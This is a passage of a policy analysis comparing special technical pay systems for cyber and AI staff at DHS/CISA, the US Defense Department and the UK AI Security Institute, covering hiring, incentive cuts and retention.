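| Leadership | 5 years or more | $123,600–$207,500 | $135,960–$228,250 |
| Executive | Significant management experience | $176,000–$239,500 | $193,600–$263,450 |

A technical specialist at the bottom of the pay range in Washington earns slightly less than the $121,785 a new GS-13 there gets in 2026. One at the top earns almost $39,000 more than the GS cap. As at the SEC, the pay advantage is greatest for senior staff.

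CTMS barely addresses how these salaries compare with those of GS colleagues. The regulation, still in force in July 2026 according to eCFR's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS)* (2021), requires DHS to address internal equity among CTMS employees. But two analysts on the same CISA team can do similar work under different pay systems, with different maximum salaries and rules for raises.

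### Several hundred hires instead of 2,000

In 2021, DHS's chief human capital officer said the department planned to start CTMS with about 150 positions, according to Federal News Network. DHS took six months to make the first hire. By June 2024, it had made 345 offers and had 189 CTMS employees at CISA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the department's central technology office, according to Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot* (2024). Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, told a House committee that DHS had taken too long to launch the system and had hired more slowly than expected.

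DHS still had almost 2,000 cyber vacancies at that point. CTMS had been adding about 90 people a year since its first hire, so filling them all would have taken more than 20 years, even if no one left. The inspector general later reported that DHS had hired only several hundred people through CTMS since 2021, compared with an estimate of 2,000, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*.

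The slow start also made each recruit expensive. The $62 million set-up cost comes to about $328,000 for each of the 189 employees in the system in June 2024, not counting salaries or the cost of running it after 2021. If DHS had hired 2,000 people, the set-up cost would have been $31,000 each. A custom-built pay system makes financial sense only if the agency hires many people through it.

Hysen also told Congress that 94 percent of CTMS hires stayed for two years, a rate he described as better than the technology industry's. This is weak evidence of retention, because the first recruit had arrived only about 25 months earlier and hiring was slow throughout the first year, so very few people could have completed two years. If he meant that 94 percent of everyone hired so far was still there, most of them had served less than two years. About half of the hires were also at the entry level,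 where people may want to gain experience before moving on.

The law caused little of the delay. CTMS is exempt from the normal veterans' preference rules that made hiring difficult for the Tech Force, although DHS must still consider whether veterans are available. CTMS can also pay far more than the GS cap. DHS used its freedom to redesign everything at once, including testing, job levels, salaries and performance reviews, whereas DARPA had used its 1998 power only to make job offers without the usual formalities. After passing the tests, CTMS recruits may still wait a long time for a security clearance, and the inspector general listed complex clearance requirements among the department's problems in hiring technical staff.

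### Immigration enforcement joins CTMS

In November 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people, said it would use CTMS more to hire technical staff. Its acting chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, told an industry conference that the system "definitely pays them what they're worth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025). ICE had received a very large increase in funding that year to expand deportations.

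Goetz's office used AI to sort about 60,000 applicants' resumes in three or four days, with staff checking the results. He estimated that doing this by hand would have taken about two years, MeriTalk reports. Sorting resumes is only the first stage, and every candidate for a CTMS job still has to pass a test that Goetz praised as "very, very technical".

ICE wanted to strengthen its security, but also to modernize its operations with automation and organize its data. The CTMS regulation covers work related to the department's cybersecurity responsibilities. That clearly includes a specialist who protects ICE's databases, but it may not include one who builds an app for deportation officers. CISA had trouble with the same distinction when it decided who should receive its incentive. DHS has defined cyber work fairly broadly, and in June 2026 it was recruiting data scientists and AI specialists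 through CTMS, according to the DHS job notice *Data Science*.

It is unclear how many people ICE has hired through CTMS. Each part of DHS pays for its own CTMS employees, so a part with more money can hire more of them under the same salary rules. In late 2025, ICE was expanding, CISA had lost much of its staff, and DHS was reassigning employees from other parts of the department to immigration enforcement. CTMS was created to strengthen cyber defense, but it could therefore move specialists away from CISA, which does most of that work.

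### Ending the incentive before there was a replacement

CISA had told the auditors that it would need until the summer of 2026 to fix the incentive, but by early December 2025 the agency had decided to abolish it. Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025) first reported the decision. Staff in non-cyber positions were to lose the payments on April 4, 2026, and everyone else by September 30, according to an internal document that Cybersecurity Dive saw.

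CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said that the incentive had only been meant to last until CTMS was operational, and also cited good stewardship of taxpayers' money. The first reason doesn't explain the timing, since CTMS had been operating for four years. CISA had probably kept the incentive because CTMS covered so few people, and the audit then made it hard to defend.

CISA could end the payments without action by Congress. When special pay ended at the FBI's New York office and in the National Security Personnel System, Congress protected what existing staff earned. Retention incentives normally have no such protection, so an employee can lose the whole premium from one pay period to the next. The table shows how this would affect a GS-13 at step 1 in Washington, with a 2026 salary of $121,785.

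| Incentive rate | Yearly payment | Salary plus incentive | Cut in pay when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12,179 | $133,964 | 9% |
| 20% | $24,357 | $146,142 | 17% |
| 25% | $30,446 | $152,231 | 20% |

Even the smallest of these cuts is larger than the average cut California's city managers took, after which they became much more likely to quit. Cyber specialists might react differently, particularly if few employers are hiring.

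CTMS could have matched the old pay for many of these people. A salary of $152,000 is well within its technical range in Washington, and unlike the incentive, it would count toward the employee's pension. CISA's acting director told staff that people on the incentive "may" be moved to CTMS roles. However, the 2021 regulation requires everyone who joins CTMS to apply, and GS employees had no way to convert directly. They would have to compete for a job and pass the same tests as outside applicants.

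DHS runs CTMS, so CISA could not waive that requirement itself. A person familiar with the matter doubted that DHS would waive it, but thought CTMS was "a much better program" and that replacing the incentive was the right decision. The person was concerned about the schedule. DHS had taken about two years to hire 189 people through CTMS, and moving 500 of CISA's staff in the ten months before the deadline would have required more than six times that pace.

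The Pentagon handled a similar problem more cautiously. In October 2026, days before a new incentive program was due to cut some troops' cyber pay, it let the military services keep their old payments for a year (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP 'transition plan'*).

### What is known about September 30, 2026

CISA does not appear to have announced whether it stopped the last payments on September 30 as planned. It is also unclear how many people lost money, moved to CTMS first, or resigned over the change. If CISA followed its schedule, support staff lost their payments in April, and people in cyber positions who had not found a CTMS job lost theirs by the end of September.

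Soon afterward, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's response to software vulnerabilities, announced that she was leaving after nearly six years at the agency and planned to start a new job in November, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Her departure is very weak evidence about the incentive, since senior specialists change jobs for many reasons and it isn't known whether she received it.

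CISA planned to end the incentive for support staff before cyber staff, so between April and September only cyber staff would have received it. CISA could use its own figures to compare resignations in the two groups over that period. If they rose sharply only among support staff, the lost pay would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups have different job prospects, and cyber staff might have begun leaving before their own payments stopped. CISA would also need accurate records of who had been receiving the money, which it did not have at the time of the audit.

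### Losing a third of the staff, and rehiring

CISA's largest staff losses came before it decided to end the incentive, so the lost pay can't have caused them. In February 2025 the administration offered CISA employees deferred resignation, which let them stop working but stay on the payroll for several months, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Layoffs, further buyouts and reassignments followed. By the time the audit came out that September, CISA had lost about a third of its workforce.

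The incentive was still in place during those months, but it was designed to compete with outside job offers. For much of 2025, the employer was paying CISA staff to leave. An extra 25 percent does not help someone who has been laid off, and it may not keep someone who expects to be laid off next. The payments may have kept some people who would otherwise have taken a buyout, as several employees suggested, but without records there is no way to tell how many.

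The end of the incentive could still have added to the losses after December 2025, when staff learned about it. By then they had other reasons to leave, including the earlier dismissals, the risk of reassignment and a restructuring of the agency. *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts* (Geller, 2026) reports that five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked GAO in August 2026 to study the cuts because Congress did not know enough about them. *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they wanted to know which capabilities CISA had lost. To judge whether ending the incentive added to the losses, GAO would also have to separate people who resigned from those who were dismissed or took buyouts, and find out which of them had been receiving the incentive.

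By June 2026 CISA was preparing to hire hundreds of people, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*. In September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said operational teams and regional staff were the priority (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, describes the hiring as an effort to rebuild core teams.

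The incentive figures imply that CISA had roughly 3,000 employees before the cuts, so it lost about 1,000. If all 250 recruits join and nobody else leaves, they will replace about a quarter of the employees lost. They will also need time to become useful, as new hires at the SEC did.

CISA says it intends to use CTMS fully for hiring and retention, but it is unclear how many of the 250 are joining through it. The people who stayed could resent those who do. A GS-13 analyst who has just lost $30,000 a year may have to train a recruit whose CTMS salary is higher than the analyst's pay was with the incentive. The analyst can apply for the same kind of job, but would have to take the entrance tests for work they already do.

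## Cyber pay in the US Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, made it easier than DHS did for civilian cyber staff to move to higher pay. In November 2015, less than a year after authorizing CTMS at DHS, Congress let the Defense Department create the Cyber Excepted Service (CES). *DoD Instruction 1400.25, Volume 3005* (2017) set out hiring and placement rules that took effect in August 2017.

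Troops often work beside these civilians but are paid under different laws. In October 2026 the department introduced a common scheme for troops' cyber pay. The scheme would have cut many soldiers' pay, but the department postponed the cuts.

### Familiar grades with larger supplements

The Defense Department probably moved faster than DHS because it changed less. CES kept grades that match those of the General Schedule (GS), under the label GG, but gave each grade twelve steps instead of ten. Federal News Network reported that managers could offer a recruit any of the twelve steps, and that approval took less than 48 hours.

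CES employees also get one of two supplements on top of base pay. The local market supplement depends on where they work, like GS locality pay. The targeted local market supplement also depends on what they do, so a cyber defense analyst can earn more than a colleague in the same grade and office whose role does not qualify. The department's chief information officer and its undersecretary for personnel set both rates every year, according to Federal News Network. The targeted supplement covered nine roles in mid-2022, according to the Department of Defense's *Cyber Excepted Service (CES) Personnel System* (2022). The pay documents listed in the Department of War's *Defense Cyber Excepted Service (CES)* show that the department added more roles in 2025, including developers who write tools for cyber operations.

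The table draws on the Department of Defense's *Cyber Excepted Service Targeted Local Market Supplement*, a pay chart that uses the 2024 pay cap of $191,900. The last column compares the supplement with Washington's current locality rate of 33.94 percent and applies only to salaries below the cap.

| Grade | Targeted supplement | Salary at step 1 | First step at the cap | Premium over GS pay in Washington |
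|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG-13 | 58% | about $139,900 | None | 18% |
| GG-14 | 50% | $156,906 | Step 8 | 12% |
| GG-15 | 48% | $182,101 | Step 3 | 10% |

The two extra steps are worth about $9,300 a year to a GG-13 employee but nothing to a GG-15, because ten of the twelve GG-15 steps have the same capped salary. CES therefore benefits mid-career staff most, unlike CTMS, which most benefits senior specialists.

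The supplement is a percentage of base pay, so rising locality pay can erode it, as happened to the IT rates of 2001. The annual review gives officials a chance to prevent that.

### A right to refuse

The 2015 law let people already in their posts refuse conversion to CES. If someone refused, the department could convert the post only after that person left. This approach was much gentler than that of the National Security Personnel System, which Congress repealed in 2009.

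Federal News Network reported that staff who converted could receive the targeted supplement and join a job-swap program, both closed to those who stayed on the GS. Converting could raise a GG-13's pay by up to 18 percent if the role was listed. Someone in an unlisted role had much less to gain and might reasonably have worried about leaving the competitive service, where most federal jobs are. CES posts do not give recruits a way into that service. The Defense Information Systems Agency's vacancy notice for a supervisor, *SUPV IT SPECIALIST (SYSANALYSIS)*, states that the job does not make its holder eligible for conversion to the competitive service.

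Voluntary conversion leaves colleagues on different pay scales, but those who are paid less may have chosen not to convert. That should cause less resentment than a premium they couldn't get. Analysts whose roles the department has left off the list of eligible roles don't have that choice.

CES covers the agency that operates the department's networks, the cyber commands of the individual services, and U.S. Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks. According to the Department of War's *Cyber Excepted Service (CES) Personnel System*, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 extended eligibility to critical roles in other organizations that support Cyber Command. The department's description includes no headcount. DefenseScoop's *Air Force aims to get more civilians into Cyber Excepted Service* describes a push to bring more staff into CES, with the targeted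 supplements as the main attraction, so the Air Force evidently still had eligible people outside the system.

It is unclear whether CES has reduced attrition. RAND's *DoD Cyber Excepted Service Options for Use of Compensation Flexibilities* examined how the department could use its pay powers, but RAND did the analysis between April 2019 and July 2020, before the department issued its 2022 guide to the targeted supplement. Neither GAO nor the department appears to have published a comparison of departure rates between staff who receive the supplement and similar staff who don't. Even that comparison could mislead, because staff who planned to leave soon had little reason to convert to CES.

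### Technical pay in defense intelligence

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive US networks, is part of the Defense Department, but its civilian employees are not in CES. They are in a separate system for defense intelligence staff, which also uses GG grades and targeted supplements.

*Targeted Local Market Supplement for Selected DCIPS Cyber Certified Work Roles* (2026), a pay chart from the Defense Civilian Intelligence Personnel System, adds 80 percent to base pay for three cyber roles at GG-11, 70 percent at GG-12 and GG-13, and 65 percent at the top two grades. A certified exploitation analyst, who looks for ways into a target's systems, gets $154,573 at GG-13, step 1. That is 27 percent more than a new GS-13 earns in Washington, compared with a premium of 18 percent in CES. An experienced GG-11 at step 12 gets $156,946, slightly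 more than the new GG-13.

The chart covers the intelligence system as a whole, so it doesn't show whether NSA pays these rates or how many people receive them. A December 2019 law separately lets NSA's director pay cyber staff up to $228,000 at 2026 rates. The limit rises to the vice president's salary for people the director certifies by name. NSA keeps most of its staffing figures secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the higher pay keeps staff from leaving.

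### A common scheme for troops

Basic military pay depends on rank and years served, so a service that wants to pay its cyber specialists more adds a monthly payment. Each service had designed its own payments. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon announces ‘Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay’* (2026), government watchdogs had found that the services applied their incentives inconsistently, so troops doing the same job could receive different amounts.

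In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay (C-MIP) as a common replacement. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top cyber adviser, said officials had developed it in 60 days and that such schemes normally take years.

Troops can receive both kinds of pay under C-MIP, skill incentive pay and special duty pay. Skill incentive pay rises through three levels (basic, senior and master) in five work roles: cyberspace operators, exploitation analysts, the capabilities developers who build their tools, host analysts (who look for intruders on individual computers) and network analysts (who look for them in network traffic). Special duty pay goes to people in demanding jobs, such as instructors and certified trainers for the work roles. By contrast, the Army's rules for fiscal 2024 required soldiers to give up special duty pay to receive the main cyber payment, according to U.S. Army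 Cyber Command's *FACT SHEET* (2024).

### Why many soldiers stood to lose money

The Army's older scheme, Cyber Assignment Incentive Pay, was fairly generous at the basic level. The monthly ranges below come from the Army Board for Correction of Military Records' *Record of Proceedings* (2025), about a soldier's claim for missing payments. The changes come from Bloomberg's *US Hackers Face $1,000 Monthly Pay Cut in Controversial Plan* (2026) and from Lawrence, who described an Army chart dated September 14, 2026.

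| Skill level | Monthly payment under the Army scheme | Planned change under C-MIP |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $200–$1,000 | Cut of up to $1,000 |
| Senior | $300–$1,250 | Cuts in nearly all five roles |
| Master | $500–$1,500 | Raise of up to $3,500 |

The soldier in that case had qualified as a basic-level exploitation analyst in June 2023, a role for which Army guidance set a rate of $1,000 a month. If that rate still applied in 2026, the largest planned cut would have removed the whole payment, or $12,000 a year. Soldiers on the Army scheme signed agreements to serve for one to three years in an approved post. The agreements stated the monthly amount and how long it would last, so recipients had good reason to count on the money.

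The cuts arose because C-MIP was to replace the old payments. In February the Army had written that some of its existing incentives would end once the department approved a cyber skill payment. Across the services, troops stood to lose between $100 and $1,000 a month from October 1, according to Lawrence. The Air Force had started its own incentive only the year before and probably faced similar trouble. The Navy had paid extra for just one cyber role, so it expected that eligible sailors would generally gain. To equalize pay across its services without cuts, a department has to match the most generous service, which costs more.

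Raises at the top would cost very little. According to InternetUA's *Пентагон переглянув доплати кіберфахівцям США, можливе скорочення до $1 тис* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an NDTV report, Cyber Command's core force has more than 6,000 people but only about two dozen masters. Giving 24 masters the maximum raise of $3,500 a month would cost about $1 million a year. The Pentagon could cover that by cutting the pay of 84 people at the basic level by $1,000 a month.

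Training one master can take several years and cost more than $1.5 million, according to the same summary, so the raises would pay for themselves if they kept one extra master a year. The Army bonus research also somewhat supports paying the best people more, since the most able soldiers barely responded to a flat $10,000 offer. But future masters have to come from the basic level, so there will be fewer candidates if soldiers at that level leave after losing $12,000 a year.

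The department also gave the services their instructions only three weeks before the launch, according to *The Pentagon’s new cyber mastery incentive model promised a ‘new era.’* (Lawrence, 2026). The Army turned to a temporary pay protection policy, and its top cyber officer sent commanders talking points that suggested they discuss financial help with worried soldiers, such as a loan program. A former defense official said that a badly introduced incentive sends "the exact opposite signal that you intended".

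### One year at the higher rate

On October 1, the day C-MIP took effect, the Pentagon issued a memo that postponed the cuts. Until September 30, 2027, eligible troops get C-MIP or their service's older payment, whichever is higher. In the Army example, the exploitation analyst keeps $1,000 a month for the year, while a master moves to the new rate immediately. News of the memo evidently spread slowly, as the head of Army Cyber Command was still reassuring soldiers about their pay on October 12 (Ceder, 2026, *‘Nobody’s losing pay’*).

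The rule applies to troops in Cyber Operational Forces 1 and 2 who have qualified in one of the five roles. These groups include the Cyber Mission Force, whose teams carry out Cyber Command's operations, and the headquarters that support it. Everyone else stays on the older payments, including people in the same two groups who work in other roles. According to guidance quoted by the Army Board for Correction of Military Records, the Army's highest-paid tier in fiscal 2022 included data engineers and analytical support officers. Neither role is on the C-MIP list. People in such roles keep their existing payments for now but can't earn the larger payments for masters.

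The services have until January 1, 2027, to submit revised pay plans, which the Pentagon's personnel office must approve. The department must then decide whether to add roles and units, and whether troops have had enough time to gain higher qualifications. If it does nothing before the rule ends, troops covered by C-MIP will be paid only for their skill level and special duties, and the postponed cuts will take effect.

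Extending the rule would avoid those cuts, but paying everyone the higher of two rates costs more than either scheme alone. The department could instead keep the old payments only for current recipients and reduce those payments by the amount of each later raise, as Congress did at the FBI's New York office. New troops would start on C-MIP rates, and the extra cost would fall each year.

### Paying for tested skill

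The Army's older scheme already paid for tested skill, because soldiers needed a certification as well as an approved post to qualify. C-MIP mainly changes how much each level pays. Its skill pay still depends partly on the post, since a certified network analyst outside the designated forces can't receive it.

Cyber Command's certifications test people for a particular job, so they should be a better way to select recipients than the list of professional certificates that CISA used. They may also encourage people to improve their skills. Lawrence reports that, according to the Pentagon, more than 21 percent of the Cyber Mission Force had earned higher qualifications since the June announcement. In a force of just over 6,000, that would be about 1,300 people. Some of them were probably due to qualify anyway, and others may already have had the skills and taken the test once passing it meant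 more pay.

Paying people for tested skill is fair only if they can take the tests and the payroll office acts on the results. The exploitation analyst who qualified in June 2023 said policy changes had prevented him from applying for the correct rate until October, and he had earned less than his peers for almost a year. In another case before the Army Board for Correction of Military Records, a senior network analyst qualified in November 2022, but the Army's pay portal did not accept applications until the guidance for fiscal 2024 came out. The certification was valid for only two years.

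Eligibility could also depend on rank. Under the fiscal 2022 guidance, enlisted soldiers with a basic certification as capabilities developers could receive the payment, but officers with the same certification could not.

These problems are a reason to build up training and testing before making pay depend on them. The Pentagon announced C-MIP in June, planned to cut pay in October, and only then gave troops a year to qualify for a higher level. Those who could not get a training place would have lost pay.

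The military's practice of moving people between posts also weakens the incentive. According to U.S. Cyber Command's summary of its reforms, an operator might spend three years in a critical cyber job and then have to move to an unrelated one. Many left for the private sector instead. Cyber Command now plans to let operators build long careers in the field, which may keep some people who would otherwise leave despite a monthly payment.

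### Whether the defense budget protects special pay

Congress can renew defense pay powers in the annual authorization act, as it did for DARPA, but the Cyber Excepted Service (CES) doesn't need renewing. The Department of War's *Comparison between DHA for DoW and CES* (2026) lists the expiration date of CES as "Indefinite", while the department's general power to hire people directly ends in September 2030. CES is also still in use, with new pay rates for 2026 and a wider group of eligible staff.

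Payments to troops have less protection. Joshua Stiefel, a former House Armed Services Committee staff member, told DefenseScoop that the fiscal 2027 request for cyber incentive pay was $103 million. Even if Congress provides all of it, the services can move money within their personnel accounts and often take it from bonuses and special pay to cover basic pay, food or housing. Congress also did not pass a 2027 budget before the fiscal year began, so C-MIP started under a stopgap law that kept spending at the previous year's level until mid-December. Lawrence found it unclear where the money for the new payments was coming from.

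The services can also withdraw a payment for reasons unrelated to the budget. In October 2025 the Army stopped paying extra for parachute duty in more than 22,000 posts after a study found it had more of these posts than it needed, according to the U.S. Army's *Army restructures airborne positions to improve warfighting effectiveness*. Soldiers in those posts no longer had to jump, so the change was easier to justify than a pay cut for analysts who keep doing the same work.

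Defense programs therefore have stronger legal protection than most civilian ones, but a soldier's monthly cyber payment is about as easy to remove as CISA's retention incentive was. Soldiers may take longer to leave after a cut, because most have to finish an enlistment or service agreement first, while a civilian at CISA could resign within weeks. If the postponed cuts take effect in October 2027, some of the people they drive away will not leave until 2028 or later.

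## Technical pay at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, pays some of its researchers an allowance larger than their civil service salary. Digital staff elsewhere in the British government can get an allowance too, but it is usually much smaller.

### The pay framework for digital staff

The Digital and Data Pay Framework, which the government introduced in about 2020, is the shared set of allowances that departments can adopt with central approval. In 2024 it allowed up to £10,000 a year on top of ordinary pay, and ministers were recalculating the amounts to keep up with the market, according to Civil Service World's *Government digital pay framework being revalorised*.

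The Home Office, which is responsible for policing and immigration, bases the allowance on grade and skill. Its page *What is the Recruitment Retention Allowance (RRA)?* explains that candidates can rate themselves on six skills listed in the job advertisement, and a senior specialist then reviews the ratings. People at the "baseline" level get no allowance, but those at the three levels above it do, up to "guru". New civil servants start at the bottom of the pay band, so the allowance is the main way to offer them more.

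The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* describes the payment as "non-pensionable and non-contractual". The allowance raises monthly pay without adding to the employee's pension, and the department can usually stop it more easily than it could cut a salary.

Senior posts can come with a larger payment, the pivotal role allowance, which the government created in 2013 for people who have rare skills or run major projects. In 2022 a pilot let the digital profession offer up to £45,000 a year extra (Trendall, 2022, *Government digital profession given licence to offer £45k a year extra*). In *Senior civil service pay award 2022/23*, the Cabinet Office encouraged departments to use these allowances for people who might leave.

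The framework has not solved the government's recruitment problem. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) found that 37 percent of recruitment campaigns for digital staff failed. Digital professionals made up 4 percent of the civil service, compared with an industry average of 8 to 12 percent. The auditors concluded that public pay did not attract the people the government needed, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service’s digital skills gap is ‘getting worse’ and threatening reforms*. They also criticized departments for recruiting separately, so low pay may not have been the only reason the campaigns failed.

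By May 2026, 36 organizations had adopted the framework. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), Emran Mian, the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimated that departments could save £105.5 million a year by using the framework to replace contractors with permanent staff. But he warned that departments may be unable to hire permanent staff even when they have the money, and may keep using contractors instead. Civil service headcount limits can therefore stop a department from using a pay scale that would save it money. The Government Digital Service, which sets standards for the profession, can't overrule departments on hiring or pay.

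### Why AISI's technical jobs are outside the framework

The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, AISI*, says that the post falls outside the framework because it requires deep expertise in the safety and design of frontier AI (the most capable models). The framework's limits were also far too low for what AISI wanted to pay. Adding £10,000 to AISI's highest advertised base salary, £68,770, gives £78,770, a little over half of the £145,000 that its top researchers can earn.

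The explanation is convincing for someone who designs attacks on AI models, but less convincing for the advertised job, which is to plan and coordinate technical work across teams. Candidates must have "strong technical fluency", but the advertisement lists familiarity with frontier AI or AI safety only as desirable.

The hiring rules for this post also resemble those for nontechnical staff. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, AISI can sponsor visas and hire almost any nationality for technical roles, but the program manager's advertisement offers no visa sponsorship and restricts the job mainly to British, Irish, Commonwealth and certain European nationals.

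AISI may well need excellent program managers and have to pay for them. But CISA's retention incentive spread in much the same way, from cyber specialists to people who worked alongside them.

### The two parts of an AISI salary

AISI pays technical staff a base salary, which follows civil service grades, plus a technical talent allowance. The table shows the three levels in the 2026 advertisement and the highest level AISI advertised in 2025.

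| AISI level | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Total | Allowance as a share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 | 50–55% |
| Level 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 | 47–51% |
| Level 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 | 45–49% |
| Highest level, 2025 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 | 53% |

Even the smallest allowance in the table is more than four times the £10,000 that the digital framework offered in 2024. AISI tells candidates that the division between salary and allowance is "civil service terminology" and that the allowance is part of their ordinary pay. But the division affects their pension and how secure their pay is.

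The allowance is almost certainly not pensionable. The AI Security Institute says on its careers page that it contributes 28.97 percent of base salary to an employee's pension. At the highest level, that is £19,923 a year, compared with £42,007 if the whole £145,000 counted.

The program manager's advertisement lists an employer pension contribution of £24,624, probably because the recruitment system applied the 28.97 percent rate to the full £85,000 starting package, the lowest advertised total. On base salary alone, the contribution for a Level 4 employee would be £12,311, about half the advertised amount.

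It is less clear who approves the allowance, because neither AISI nor the Treasury appears to have published the decision. DSIT, which housed AISI until July 2026, must have either fitted the allowance within the Cabinet Office's yearly limits on pay costs or obtained an exception from the Treasury.

Under a separate Treasury control, departments in 2022/23 needed the Chief Secretary to the Treasury's approval for any pay package of £150,000 or more. AISI's ceiling is £5,000 below that threshold, possibly because of the control, although no official appears to have said so. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) explains that the control is not a cap, and that salaries further above the threshold get more scrutiny. AISI could therefore seek a minister's approval to pay an exceptional researcher more.

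AISI also doesn't appear to have published the conditions for withdrawing the allowance. If the allowance is non-contractual, like the Home Office's, AISI could reduce or stop it without changing anyone's grade or base salary. A researcher on £145,000 who lost the whole allowance would take a 53 percent pay cut. By comparison, CISA's staff lost at most 20 percent of their pay when their incentive ended.

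### What £145,000 is worth

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, May 2026) reported that AISI staff other than senior leaders could earn up to £145,000, the same maximum as in the 2025 advertisements. UK consumer price inflation was between 3 and 4 percent for most of 2025. At 3.5 percent inflation, a fixed salary of £145,000 loses about £4,900 in buying power in one year and £14,200 in three.

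The allowance could shrink even if base pay keeps up with prices. Suppose the civil service raises the base salary of £68,770 by 3.5 percent, or £2,407, while AISI keeps the total at £145,000. The allowance then falls to £73,823, and the researcher's only gain is about £700 in pension contributions. Rising locality pay similarly reduced the premium for US federal IT staff. AISI hasn't published its rule for annual raises, so it is unclear whether researchers below the ceiling get the full increase.

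At the exchange rate The New York Times used, £145,000 was about $195,000, slightly below the US General Schedule cap of $197,200. The newspaper also reported that many AISI employees had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who turned down $2 million a year would earn less than a tenth of that at AISI, and adding £20,000 to the allowance would close only about 1.5 percent of the gap.

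A raise of that size could still matter to other people. A Level 4 engineer on £85,000 may be comparing AISI with an ordinary software company, a university or a nonprofit research group, and another £20,000 could decide which they choose. AISI may therefore get more from raising pay in the middle of its scale than at the top, unless it can offer leading researchers several times their current pay.

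Some recruits also give up company shares. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found AISI and chairs it, had invested early in Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. He sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. The newspaper reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called his decision "expensive" but right.

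The US Tech Force lets fellows keep receiving company shares while they work for the government. That would be hard to justify at AISI, where a researcher's findings could affect those shares' price.

### Hiring without open competition

The British civil service must normally appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, and the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces the rules. A 2010 law allows exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the AI Security Institute asked for help in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying.

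The Commission responded with "class approvals", in which it agrees in advance on a type of job and a method of choosing people for it, including technical and behavioral interviews. AISI can then appoint a limited number of people who fit those conditions, without an open competition for each post. AISI reports these appointments to the Commission, which monitors whether AISI has kept to the conditions. The Commission later let DSIT make more appointments this way, and has since extended class approvals to other organizations.

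This arrangement keeps the kind of outside check that the IRS lost in 2009, but the public can see little of how AISI uses class approvals. The Commission publishes individual exceptions only for directors and above (Pay Band 2 and up), so most research appointments would not appear. Its account also doesn't say how many people AISI has hired this way or how much time the approvals saved.

The Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period", but doesn't say how long. An expert appointed under an exception would normally have to win an open competition to stay permanently. This would do AISI little harm if most researchers planned to leave after two or three years anyway. But a researcher who wanted to stay would have to compete for a job they were already doing, when they had become most useful.

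AISI hires some staff by exception. Its ordinary process for technical jobs consists of a CV and short statement, one or two skills assessments, and two to four interviews, including one with senior leaders. Meeting the security requirements can take longer. Not all jobs require vetting, but the two more common levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten or more. AISI can therefore offer a foreign researcher a job more easily than it can give them access to secret work.

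AISI still has a considerable advantage in being able to recruit abroad. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco and leads the team that tries to break through the safeguards on AI models.

### What is known about retention

AISI doesn't appear to have published an attrition rate or an average length of stay. It was founded in late 2023 and has grown quickly, so the average would be low because many staff joined recently. A more useful figure would be the share of researchers hired in 2024 who were still there two years later.

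Leadership changes are easier to see. The careers page quotes Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, the former research director. In May 2026 AISI had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, and in June it advertised for a permanent one. By late November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. These changes are weak evidence of whether the allowance keeps ordinary researchers, because the £145,000 ceiling doesn't apply to senior leaders.

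Some staff described working at AISI as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they never planned to stay for a whole career. As at DARPA, planned turnover doesn't have to harm the work if colleagues preserve what departing staff know. AISI has put some of its knowledge into software, including Inspect, its published framework for testing models. Other knowledge is harder to pass on, such as how to negotiate access with a particular company or recognize a misleading test result.

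The clearest sign that leaders at the AI Security Institute (AISI) are worried about retention is a 2026 job advertisement, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, for someone to work on the technical allowance, retention and complicated senior pay cases. It described these as top priorities for AISI's director and chief technical officer. The recruit would also develop "non-standard reward approaches" and maintain data on what other employers pay.

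One measure of success in the job was "improved clarity and momentum" on senior pay and the allowance, which suggests that important questions were still open almost three years after AISI began. The job's existence doesn't prove that people were leaving in large numbers, since a sensible employer might appoint such a person before it had a problem.

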